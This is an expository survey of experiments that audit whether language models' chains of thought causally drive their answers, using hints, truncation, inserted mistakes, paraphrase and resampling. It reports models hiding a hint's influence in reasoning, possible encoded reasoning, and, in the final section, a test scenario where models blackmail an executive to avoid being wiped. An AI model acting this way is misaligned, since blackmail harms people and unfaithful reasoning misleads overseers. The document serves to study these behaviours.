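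If the hinted reasoning mentions the hint, pasting it into a hint-free prompt is still a problem because the text reintroduces the hint.

### Reasoning as a mediator in two experiments

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, brought these definitions to chains of thought. Their treatment was a change to the question itself. GPT-4 might turn "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" into the same question about Neptune, which has a different answer. The researchers then paired the original question with the reasoning for the new one, and the new question with the original reasoning. They measured each effect as the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original pairing:

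| Model and task | Natural indirect effect | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K (word problems) | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 21.0 | 30.0 |

Swapping the reasoning hurt GPT-4 more than ChatGPT on StrategyQA but less on GSM8K. Paul and colleagues examined GPT-4's output and found that it often treated the swapped-in reasoning as wrong and went on to write correct steps. A low indirect effect here is therefore partly a sign of competence. Because GPT-4 could write more reasoning after the swap, the experiment did not hold all the reasoning fixed.

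For most of their twelve models, the researchers used reasoning written by GPT-4 in place of the model's own. They called the results controlled direct and indirect effects, though Pearl uses "controlled" differently. On StrategyQA, replacing ChatGPT's own reasoning with GPT-4's lowered its indirect effect from 15.3 to 2.6 and raised its direct effect from 9.1 to 13.6. An auditor who wants to know how a model uses its own reasoning should therefore be wary of results obtained with another model's reasoning.

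Paul and colleagues also suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning, because ChatGPT and Llama-2-7B-Chat had larger direct than indirect effects. But in the same results, ChatGPT's indirect effect on GSM8K (57.8) was larger than its direct effect (16.6). These models are now old, and the study is most useful today as an example of method.

Macar and colleagues used a hint as the treatment, which is closer to the invented example. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They ran each version 100 times and selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

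They then cut each chain after its first sentence, its second, and so on to the end. At each cut, they pasted the text up to that point into the hint-free prompt and let the model finish 100 times. This measures how much influence the hint has through the first i sentences when the model writes everything after them without the hint.

The pasted sentences reliably made the hinted answer more common. The rate usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase, and the model did not immediately backtrack from what it had supposedly written. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They propose that the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and that the bias accumulates. They contrast this with the view that the model settles on the hinted answer first and then invents a justification.

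The results overstate the average indirect effect because they chose only chains that had already ended in the hinted answer, while the average would include hinted reasoning that ended elsewhere. Pasting in more of a chain that reached the same answer without a hint would presumably also raise the rate. Such chains would make a good control, because only the difference between the hinted and unhinted rates could be attributed to the hint. Another of their findings avoids this selection problem because it covers the full collection of runs. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint.

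For the job applications, the researchers estimated mediation by regression instead. They compared runs where the candidate had a stereotypically Black female name with runs where the name was stereotypically White and male. On average across eight CVs, the sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, although the mediation was statistically significant for only five of them. The researchers set the names but only observed the sentences, so this figure, unlike the transplant results, depends on the assumption that no other part of the reasoning affected both whether a sentence appeared and what the decision was.

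### Necessity and sufficiency

An auditor who changes one step and sees no effect may have found a step the model doesn't use, or one that duplicates earlier work. In a LessWrong post about their research, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe this as the difference between "and" and "or". In an "and" case, the answer depends on both the step and the steps before it, so corrupting the step changes the answer. In an "or" case, either is enough. For example, a correct check of a correct calculation could produce the answer by itself, but corrupting the check doesn't change the answer while the calculation is intact.

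The True-Thinking Score, which Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, propose, combines a test for each case. Let y* be the answer that the model gives after its full chain of thought, s the step, s′ a corrupted version of it, c the text of the earlier steps and c′ a corrupted version of that text. The two quantities are:

Necessity = P(y* | q, do(c, s)) − P(y* | q, do(c, s′))

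Sufficiency = P(y* | q, do(c′, s)) − P(y* | q, do(c′, s′))

The score is the average of their absolute values, because a step that leads the model toward a wrong answer still affects the answer.

Suppose the model gives y* a probability of 0.97 with every step intact and 0.96 with only a checking step corrupted. With the earlier steps corrupted, the probability is 0.70 if the check is intact and 0.10 if it isn't. Necessity is then 0.01, which on its own would make the check look useless, but sufficiency is 0.60, and the score, which averages the two, is 0.305. A step with 0.305 on both tests would get the same score, so an auditor learns more from the two numbers than from their average.

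To corrupt a step, the researchers added a random offset between −3 and 3 to each of its numbers. If the step had no numbers, they deleted it. They then appended "The final result is" immediately after the step and recorded the probability of y*.

They tested eleven models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, and called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. A few steps had most of the influence. When a 7-billion-parameter model worked on harder competition problems, the mean score was around 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. High- and low-scoring steps were mixed within the same chain of thought, and most of the low-scoring ones were calculations.

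Zhao and colleagues checked the score by deleting steps and prompting the model again with the remaining ones. For Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average reasoning length fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but those figures give one third.

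"Decorative" may be too strong for some of these steps. Because the model has to answer as soon as the step ends, the score leaves out any effect the step would have had on later reasoning. A step that defines a variable may make no difference to an immediate guess, even if the rest of the solution depends on it. This may also partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss some causal pathways and describe it as a probe. A low score is better evidence that a step didn't affect the answer at that point than that the model could have skipped it from the start. The deletion test supports a stronger conclusion, but only about removing steps from a chain the model had already finished.

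### Claims about one run

All of these effects are averages over many runs. In the hint example, the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% of runs without it. A reader of one transcript in which the model saw the hint and gave the hinted answer may want to know whether the model would have answered differently in that run without the hint.

The averages only narrow the chance that the hint made the difference in the transcript to between two-thirds and one. Out of 100 hinted runs, 60 give the hinted answer. If each run were replayed without the hint but with the same sampling noise, about 20 of the 100 would give that answer. So at most 20 of the 60 would have given it anyway, and at least 40 would have changed.

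A more exact figure depends on how the sampler works. Suppose the model answers immediately with a single token and there are only two possible answers. With the Gumbel sampler described earlier, removing the hint would change exactly 40 of the 60. Another sampler might order the answers from most to least probable, give each a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, and use a random number to pick one. With the hint, the hinted answer comes first and covers 0 to 0.6. Without it, the other answer comes first and covers 0 to 0.8, so all 60 would change. Both samplers produce the same answers at the same rates, so no experiment that draws fresh noise for each run could tell them apart.

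*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* shows how to proceed when nobody saved the noise. At each position, the token in the transcript must have had the highest total of score and noise, so the algorithm randomly draws noise values that meet this condition. It then changes the model or the prompt and generates the text again with these values. Many noise values fit the same transcript, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts.

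The researchers applied this to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B to see how common ways of modifying a model change individual texts. Modifications meant to be narrow had wider side effects. For example, some that targeted gender also changed completions unrelated to gender. Comparing the same text before and after makes such changes easier to see than comparing two batches of unrelated samples.

The paper acknowledges that this assumes a sampler that adds independent noise to each token's score. With such a sampler, the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution to reproduce the model's probabilities. But the reasons given for assuming that kind of sampler are simplicity and precedent, mainly its long use in research on human choice. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise for a more modest purpose, as an adjustable control on how closely newly generated student writing resembles an original.

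Longer texts add a difficulty, because each noise value is tied to a position in the text. If removing the hint makes the model use one extra word early on, every later noise value is applied in a different context than in the original run. The replay is still well defined, but it may soon share little with the original except the question.

An auditor who knows the sampler and saved its random state can replay the run exactly and report what that system would have done. Otherwise, it is safer to report the range from two-thirds to one, since it holds for any sampler. If the model always picks its most probable token, there is no sampling noise to recover, and one rerun without the hint gives the answer.

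## Editing a written step and checking the new answer

The basic experiment is simple if the auditor can edit the model's reasoning. The auditor records a run, including the chain of thought and the answer, and picks a step k to test. They keep the question and the steps before k, replace step k with s′, and delete everything after it. The model then continues from s′ to a new answer, which the auditor compares with the original to estimate the total effect of the edit.

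A model that samples its tokens may change its answer on a second run even without an edit, so the auditor should also restart it several times from the original step. Suppose the model in the pens example answers B in 48 of 50 restarts from "four packs cost £8" and in 20 of 50 restarts from "four packs cost £6". The edit lowers the probability of B by 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.71. An auditor who skipped the unedited restarts would attribute all 30 changed answers to the edit, although about two would have changed anyway.

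The auditor also has to choose which outcome to compare. Most of the studies below check whether the answer stayed the same or stayed correct. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* instead proposes checking whether a fixed body of evidence supports the answer.

### Truncation, mistakes and paraphrase

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several edits that researchers still use. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. They designed each edit to rule out one way that reasoning could be unfaithful, and did not treat any of them as conclusive.

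Two of the edits, truncation and inserted mistakes, test for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is settled. To truncate the chain, the researchers cut it after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all five, the other four probably didn't determine it. To insert a mistake, they had a language model rewrite one sentence with an error in it, and the model being tested continued from there.

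The researchers summarised each test with a number that is 0 if the answer never changes, wherever they make the edit, and rises as changes become more common. The results for five of the eight tasks were:

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
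| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three sets of school science questions. How often it changed the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

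Inserted mistakes had larger effects than truncation on all eight tasks. This makes sense because a false statement can push a model away from an answer it would have given with no reasoning. Part of the difference may also be sampling noise, since the model wrote new text after each mistake but answered immediately after each truncation.

One of the paper's examples shows how this kind of test can miss an effect. The question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what percentage of the population own at least four. The model calculated 7.2%, which was option D. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose C, 4.67%. Option D was closer to 6%, although Lanham and colleagues cite this example when they say that the model often picks the closest option in such cases. If it had done so here,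 its answer would still have been D, and the test would have recorded no change even though the model had used the edited number in its calculation.

Another possibility is that reasoning helps only because the extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots of various lengths, and accuracy didn't improve, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a newer version that replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and scores the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. The original test compared accuracy over many questions to test an explanation for the gains, while the newer version scores individual chains. A chain fails whenever the model can also reach the same answer without reasoning.

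The paraphrasing test was meant to detect encoded reasoning, in which the choice of words carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice. A language model reworded the start of the chain of thought without seeing the question, and the assistant continued from the new wording. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, which suggests that the particular wording didn't matter.

Newer models are more sensitive to wording. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models in seven ways at five points, and sampled eight continuations from each. They used only problems that all the models had solved. The models usually recovered, even from a wrong step or a random paragraph of Wikipedia. Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although the researchers had checked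 that it preserved the meaning.

Their explanation is that the paraphrases left out expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Sentences expressing doubt made up about 15% of unedited reasoning, 7% of the paraphrased text, and 8% of what the models wrote after it. Seven of the nine models also wrote less after a paraphrase, and in three of them the reasoning became about 60% shorter. A drop in accuracy after paraphrase is therefore weak evidence of a hidden code, because the paraphrase may have removed ordinary words that prompt the model to check its work. The comparison between edits is a little unfair to paraphrase, though, because paraphrasing rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other edits changed only one step.

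Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without written reasoning. On addition problems, reasoning also changed fewer answers as the models got larger and the sums got easier.

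### Inverting the first step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, audited an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The paper's structural causal model has an equation for each reasoning step and another for the answer:

sᵢ = fᵢ(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁; θ) + εᵢ

a = fₐ(q, s₁, …, sₙ; θ)

Here q is the query, θ is the model's weights, and εᵢ is sampling noise. The plus sign is schematic, since a number can't be added to a sentence. The causal graph has the same form as the one for the pens question.

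The intervention do(sₖ = s′ₖ) replaces a step with one that contradicts it, and the agent then writes the remaining steps again and gives a new answer, a*. In the reported experiments, Khanzadeh always inverted the logic of the first step. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity S of the two answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

An audit counts as a violation if S is above a threshold and the edit is strong enough that the answer ought to have changed. The paper doesn't give a value for either threshold. Its results are:

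| Category | Mean score φ | Mean similarity S | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 0.671 | 20% |

In one science audit, the agent gave almost the same answer (S = 0.97) after its first reasoning step was edited to say that humans do not cause global warming. Khanzadeh concludes that, on factual questions, the agent answers from what it learned in training and its reasoning is "theater".

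It is unclear how much data these rates are based on. The description of the experiment mentions 500 queries, but the discussion mentions 30 traces with an overall violation rate of 0.767 (23 out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.88). The rates in the table can't all come from those 30 traces, because a rate that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 traces and one that rounds to 96% requires at least another 23. The abstract is also confusing, because it gives 0.77 as the highest rate in factual and scientific domains.

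The similarity score is also a poor fit for mathematics. If the 20% of answers that counted as unchanged had a similarity of 1, the other 80% still averaged about 0.59, so the judge apparently rated changed answers as fairly similar to the originals. For numerical answers, checking whether the two numbers are equal would be simpler.

### Recovery in later steps

Even if the rates are right, they don't establish that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual view. Khanzadeh treats this as evidence against faithfulness, but the written correction is also a reasoning step, and the answer may depend on it.

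Suppose an auditor changes step 1 of the pens example to "twelve pens make three packs". The model continues, "Wait, a pack holds three pens, so that should be four packs", works out £8 again and answers B. The answer hasn't changed, so this would count as a violation. But the model may have needed the correction to get back to £8. The total effect of step 1 can be near zero even if the later steps have a large effect.

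To separate these possibilities, the auditor could stop the model right after the inverted step and ask for the answer. If the model answers B when it can write a correction but A when it can't, the later text mattered. If it answers B either way, it probably didn't need the later text, which would support Khanzadeh's conclusion. GPT-4o may well be able to answer many general-knowledge questions without the later text, but the paper doesn't report this test. Khanzadeh did find that longer traces went with more similar answers on general-knowledge queries, and suggests that a longer trace gives the agent more chances to correct itself. If so, the later steps would matter, but Khanzadeh only observed the length of the traces and didn't set it.

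Other experiments show that recovery can happen with or without a written correction. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in correct solutions to word problems and sorted the models' recoveries by hand. They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without doing so. This sense of faithfulness concerns whether the text gives a valid argument, so it differs from the causal sense.

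GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when the researchers added 101 to a number than when they added 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more announced recoveries and fewer silent ones, while the other two mostly made more silent recoveries. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number still appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the same error appeared twice. An unchanged answer is therefore less surprising if the edit contradicts something the model can still read.

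In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put an arithmetic error at the start of a reasoning model's thinking and let the model continue. On word problems from GSM8K, three DeepSeek-R1 models corrected the error during their thinking in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, they finished thinking with a wrong result but then gave the right answer. Qwen3-4B corrected the error during its thinking in 42.7% of cases and recovered afterwards in another 20.1%. On harder problems from MATH500, its figures were 81.9% and 10.8%.

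The DeepSeek results don't prove that the models ignored their thinking. When Phan and colleagues also hid the question, leaving the models only the corrupted thinking to work from, the models still found right answers after wrong thinking. In those cases, they must have used information in the thinking even though they rejected its conclusion. They may also have redone some of the working in the response that follows the thinking, which is visible text too.

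These models rarely recovered from their own errors. Without an inserted mistake, R1-8B finished its thinking with a wrong result on 17.5% of GSM8K questions, and it then gave the right answer in only about 11% of those cases. The questions a model gets wrong unaided are likely to be harder for it, so the comparison with inserted errors isn't entirely fair. But an inserted error may also stand out more than the model's own errors do, which is a reason to prefer replacement text that the model could have written itself.

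An auditor should also be careful about treating "Wait" as a sign that the model found the error. When von Recum and colleagues tried harmless edits for comparison, one model wrote "Wait" after a correct step by another model, then decided the step was right. To test whether expressing doubt helps, they also added "Wait" after each edit on a set of logic problems. When the edit was the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted early in the reasoning, the share of problems that the models mostly got right rose by 20.5 percentage points. The share rose by only 0.9 points when the edit was a wrong step, perhaps because the models already recovered from most wrong steps.

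### Edits with one correct result

In the global warming audit, it isn't clear what the agent should have answered after someone inserted a false premise, because a sensible person might reject the premise and give the same answer as before. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues avoided this problem in *Breaking the Chain* (2026) by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate text, so every edit has exactly one correct result.

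The experiments used four tasks. In RiceChem, the model fills in a true-or-false checklist about a student's chemistry answer, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted". In TabFact, it writes a formal query that tests a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it tracks the variables in a short Python function line by line and then gives the output.

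One RiceChem question asks why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight checklist items true for a student's answer and gave it a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the item on whether the student had correctly related potential energy to ionisation energy from true to false. They left the question and the student's answer unchanged, and put the edited checklist in the model's context as if the model had written it, followed by "Final grade". The model continued with 6, as the rule requires.

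Unlike in *Project Ariadne*, the model has to give the grade immediately after the checklist, so it can't correct the edit in a later step. The edit should also produce a specific grade. If the edit had only confused the model, the model might have answered 5, which would count as a change in Khanzadeh's audit but as a failure here.

A known target can also indicate where an answer came from. One of the paper's examples is a Python function that adds 1 to its input to get y and returns 2y. With an input of 3, y is 4 and the output is 8. If someone changes y to 7 in the trace, a model that follows the trace should answer 14, while a model that works from the code should still answer 8.

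Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. They turned off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models, so the results are about models that fill in a form and then answer. If m is the model's own intermediate text, m* the edited version and C the fixed rule, the model agrees with its text before the edit if its answer is C(m), and after the edit if its new answer is C(m*). The paper's main measure requires both. Averaging its results over the twelve models gives:

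| Task | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit | Agreement both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

For AVeriTeC, the paper reports a fall in agreement from about 0.72 to 0.49. These figures match the averages for eleven of the models, without the largest. More importantly, the 0.49 counts only cases where the answer agreed with the text both before and after the edit, so it can't be higher than the rate before the edit. A model that made independent slips in 30% of cases before the edit and 30% after it would agree both times in only 49% of cases. That is a fall of 21 points, even though the edit had no effect on how often the model followed the text.

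Comparing the rates before and after the edit is more informative. Agreement fell by about 15 points on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval, but by only about 5 on RiceChem, and on TabFact it rose by 19. So the claim that models stop following their intermediate text once someone edits it holds for two of the four tasks, and the RiceChem result supports it weakly at best. On TabFact, the models often failed to work out what their own queries implied, even before the edit.

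The clearest drop was on CRUXEval, where Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own trace 74% of the time and the edited trace 17% of the time. For Llama-3.1 70B, the match rate fell only from 60% to 47%. Somov and colleagues suggest that models with strong coding skills work out the result directly from the function. On AVeriTeC, too, the models could often answer correctly without the intermediate text. The eleven models tested both ways got 82% of verdicts right without a checklist and about 61% with one.

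A model may also ignore an edited trace in order to give the code's correct output. The standard prompt didn't mention that anyone might edit the intermediate text, so the researchers told the models to follow it even if it contradicted the rest of the prompt. On AVeriTeC, the strongest version of this instruction raised Qwen-3 32B's rate of agreement both times from 0.50 to 0.76, but lowered Qwen-3 8B's from 0.31 to 0.21. On CRUXEval, Qwen-3 8B stayed at 0.30. The lack of an instruction evidently explains some of the failures, but not in every model or task.

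Training also had mixed results. The researchers trained Qwen-3 8B on pairs of responses in which the preferred one followed the edited text. On RiceChem, the rate at which the model's answer agreed with its checklist both before and after the edit rose from 0.52 to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, agreement before the edit rose from 0.72 to 0.93, but the rate of agreement both before and after fell from 0.31 to 0.29. A model can therefore become much more consistent with its own checklist without responding more to changes in it.

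### Corrections and corruptions

In the experiments, the researchers introduced an error if the model had filled in the intermediate text correctly, and substituted the correct version if it had made a mistake. Most models followed the corruptions more often than the corrections, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix a model's decisions by correcting its checklist. The difference was largest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC.

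But the type of edit depended on whether the model had got the text right, so the corrected cases were probably harder than the corrupted ones. Difficulty is then a confounder, as it was for the checking step. A model that misjudges a student's answer may also be worse at following any checklist about it, correct or corrupted. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could give the model both a correct and a corrupted checklist for every question, regardless of what it wrote.

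The paper's example of a successful correction also shows why agreement before the edit matters. Qwen-3 8B gave another student's answer a 6, then a 2 after the researchers supplied the correct checklist, which had two items marked true. The paper says the original checklist supported a grade of 6, but only four of its items were marked true. The model had therefore miscounted or used something other than the checklist the first time. The paper's main measure requires the grade to match the checklist both before and after the edit, so this case counts as a failure.

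### Letting a tool apply the rule

A model might fail to follow an edited checklist because it bases its answer on something else, or because it can't apply the rule reliably. Somov and colleagues tried to remove the second problem by giving eight of the models a software tool that applied the rule and produced the answer. In RiceChem, for example, the model passed its list of true and false values to the tool, which counted the true ones and returned the grade.

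This nearly closed the gap between agreement before the edit and agreement both before and after it. The remaining gap was below 0.03 for most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions on RiceChem were two small models, Gemma-2 2B (0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18), which apparently had trouble copying the checklist into the required format. The size of the improvement is less certain, because some of the starting gaps for this experiment differ from those in the main results. For Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC, the paper gives a starting gap of 0.63 in one place and 0.41 in the other.

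Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule. For CRUXEval, however, they conclude that the tool blocked a shortcut by preventing the models from computing the output from the code. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since the tool both applies the rule and prevents the model from choosing the answer in any other way. A better test of difficulty would be to show the model the checklist without the student's answer and ask for the grade. If the model counts correctly then, but not when it can see the student's answer, difficulty with counting doesn't fully explain the apparent unfaithfulness.

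The tool is a good solution for a teacher who wants an edited checklist to change the grade, whichever explanation is right. But it makes the final answer depend entirely on the quality of the intermediate text. With the tool, average accuracy barely changed on RiceChem (from 0.28 to 0.29), but it fell from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC, from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval and from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact.

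## Replacing a step with text the model could have written

Most of the edits in the previous section gave the model's reasoning a step that the model would almost never have written. The intervention do(S = s′) has a definite result for any s′, because the network computes probabilities for whatever prefix it receives. But if the model would write s′ only once in a million runs, the result describes its behaviour in a situation that almost never arises. GPT-4o, for example, is unlikely to start an answer about the climate by denying that humans affect it. Inserting such a denial may reveal more about how it handles strange text than about how it normally reaches its answers.

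The alternative is to let the model write the replacement. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. The usual way to get on-policy text is resampling, which means cutting the reasoning off just before a step and letting the model continue from there many times.

### Resampling a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to measure how much each sentence of a chain of thought matters. For a sentence Sᵢ, the procedure is:

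1. Keep the question and all the sentences before Sᵢ. Let the model write 100 continuations from there, each of which begins with a new sentence Tᵢ.
2. Convert Sᵢ and each Tᵢ into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and discard the continuations whose Tᵢ is too similar to Sᵢ.
3. Let the model write another 100 continuations with Sᵢ in place.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

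The importance of the sentence is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

where A′ is the final answer after the model rewrites the sentence, A is the final answer with Sᵢ in place, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over answers a of P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

It is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

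Step 3 of the pens example is "four packs cost £8". Suppose that 60 of the 100 new continuations begin by restating this step and the other 40 begin with something else. Suppose also that the model answers B in 95% of the runs that keep step 3, 95% of the 60 restatements and 70% of the other 40, and answers A in the rest. The importance of step 3 is then 0.7 log(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.05), or about 0.32 with natural logarithms. Without the filter in the second stage, the 60 restatements would be included, which would shrink the difference in answers and reduce the importance to about 0.07.

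Sorting continuations by their content is conditioning, but it doesn't bias the comparison here because all the continuations share the same entire prefix. The comparison therefore matches an experiment in which the auditor inserts a sentence with a different meaning, chosen at random in proportion to how often the model would write it.

The weak point of this method is judging whether a replacement differs in meaning from the original. Bogdan and colleagues set the similarity threshold at the median for all their pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of the replacements count as different regardless of how much their meanings differ. An embedding may also rate "four packs cost £6" as very close to "four packs cost £8", since only one digit differs. The filter would then discard the replacements that test whether the model uses the number.

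### Plans and second thoughts

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of an average chain takes more than 14,000 continuations.

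Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, had higher importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When the researchers used the older method of forcing an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations scored highest. Both results can be right, because a calculation changes the answer the model would give immediately, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually redo the calculation if someone removes it.

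In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started towards 20, reasoning that each of the five digits takes four bits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. This rise doesn't show up when the model is forced to answer immediately.

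The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter model on the same problems, although ten problems is a narrow base for a general claim about reasoning.

### A score with a direction

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its answer or away from it. It can also rise because probability moves between two answers that are of no interest. When nearly all the replacements repeat the original sentence, the filter leaves too few runs for a stable estimate. Bogdan and colleagues concede that estimates can be unstable with fewer than about ten runs.

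Du and colleagues prefer a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage. If y* is the answer the model originally gave, c the text before the step and s the step itself, then

advantage = P(y* | q, c, s) − P(y* | q, c)

The second term averages over everything the model might write next, including restatements of s, so no filter is needed. For step 3 of the pens example, the second term is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85, and the advantage is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10.

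That 0.10 is also the chance that the model would have written a different step (0.4) multiplied by the difference that step would have made (0.25). A step that the model always writes therefore has an advantage of zero, even if a different step would have ruined the answer. Du and colleagues accept this, because such a step adds nothing to what one could already predict. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model answered B because of step 3 needs the two factors separately. If the first factor is close to zero, resampling rarely produces a different step, so the auditor has to draw far more runs or write a replacement by hand to estimate the second.

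Du and colleagues used 50 continuations per step and found that few steps had much influence. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of the original answer by more than ten percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. On their main test problems, only 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, were consequential. These steps were also hard to identify by reading. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The remark had no effect in one place, but in the other it led to a sign error and raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. Four language models rated the steps from the text alone, and the best of them scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

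Du and colleagues also tested a hint on 100 moral questions. Without the hint, 58% of the small model's responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. Because the hint stayed in the prompt, the model could reach the hinted answer whatever the reasoning contained, and it agreed with the hint 95% of the time. Macar and colleagues had instead moved the hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint, which would explain the apparent conflict with their finding that a hint's influence builds up gradually over the reasoning.

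### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues used resampling to test whether self-preservation explains why some models resort to blackmail. In a scenario adapted from research at Anthropic, a model called Alex handles a company's email. It learns from the inbox that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Their reasoning can include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which suggests that self-preservation is the motive.

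The researchers generated 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, the largest of which were DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Qwen3 and Llama with more than 200 billion parameters. They sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model classified the sentences by function and sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

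The importance score from *Thought Anchors* was about the same for all kinds of sentence. One problem is that a model may write the same idea again a few sentences after someone removes it, as happened with the inserted errors that models later corrected. Macar and colleagues therefore measured each sentence's resilience. They resampled from the sentence and searched the new text for the closest match to the original. If the match was similar enough, they resampled again from where it appeared, and they repeated this until no match was similar enough. Resilience is the number of rounds the content survives. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, at roughly one to four rounds, while plans survived longer.

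A stricter importance score uses only runs in which the content never returns:

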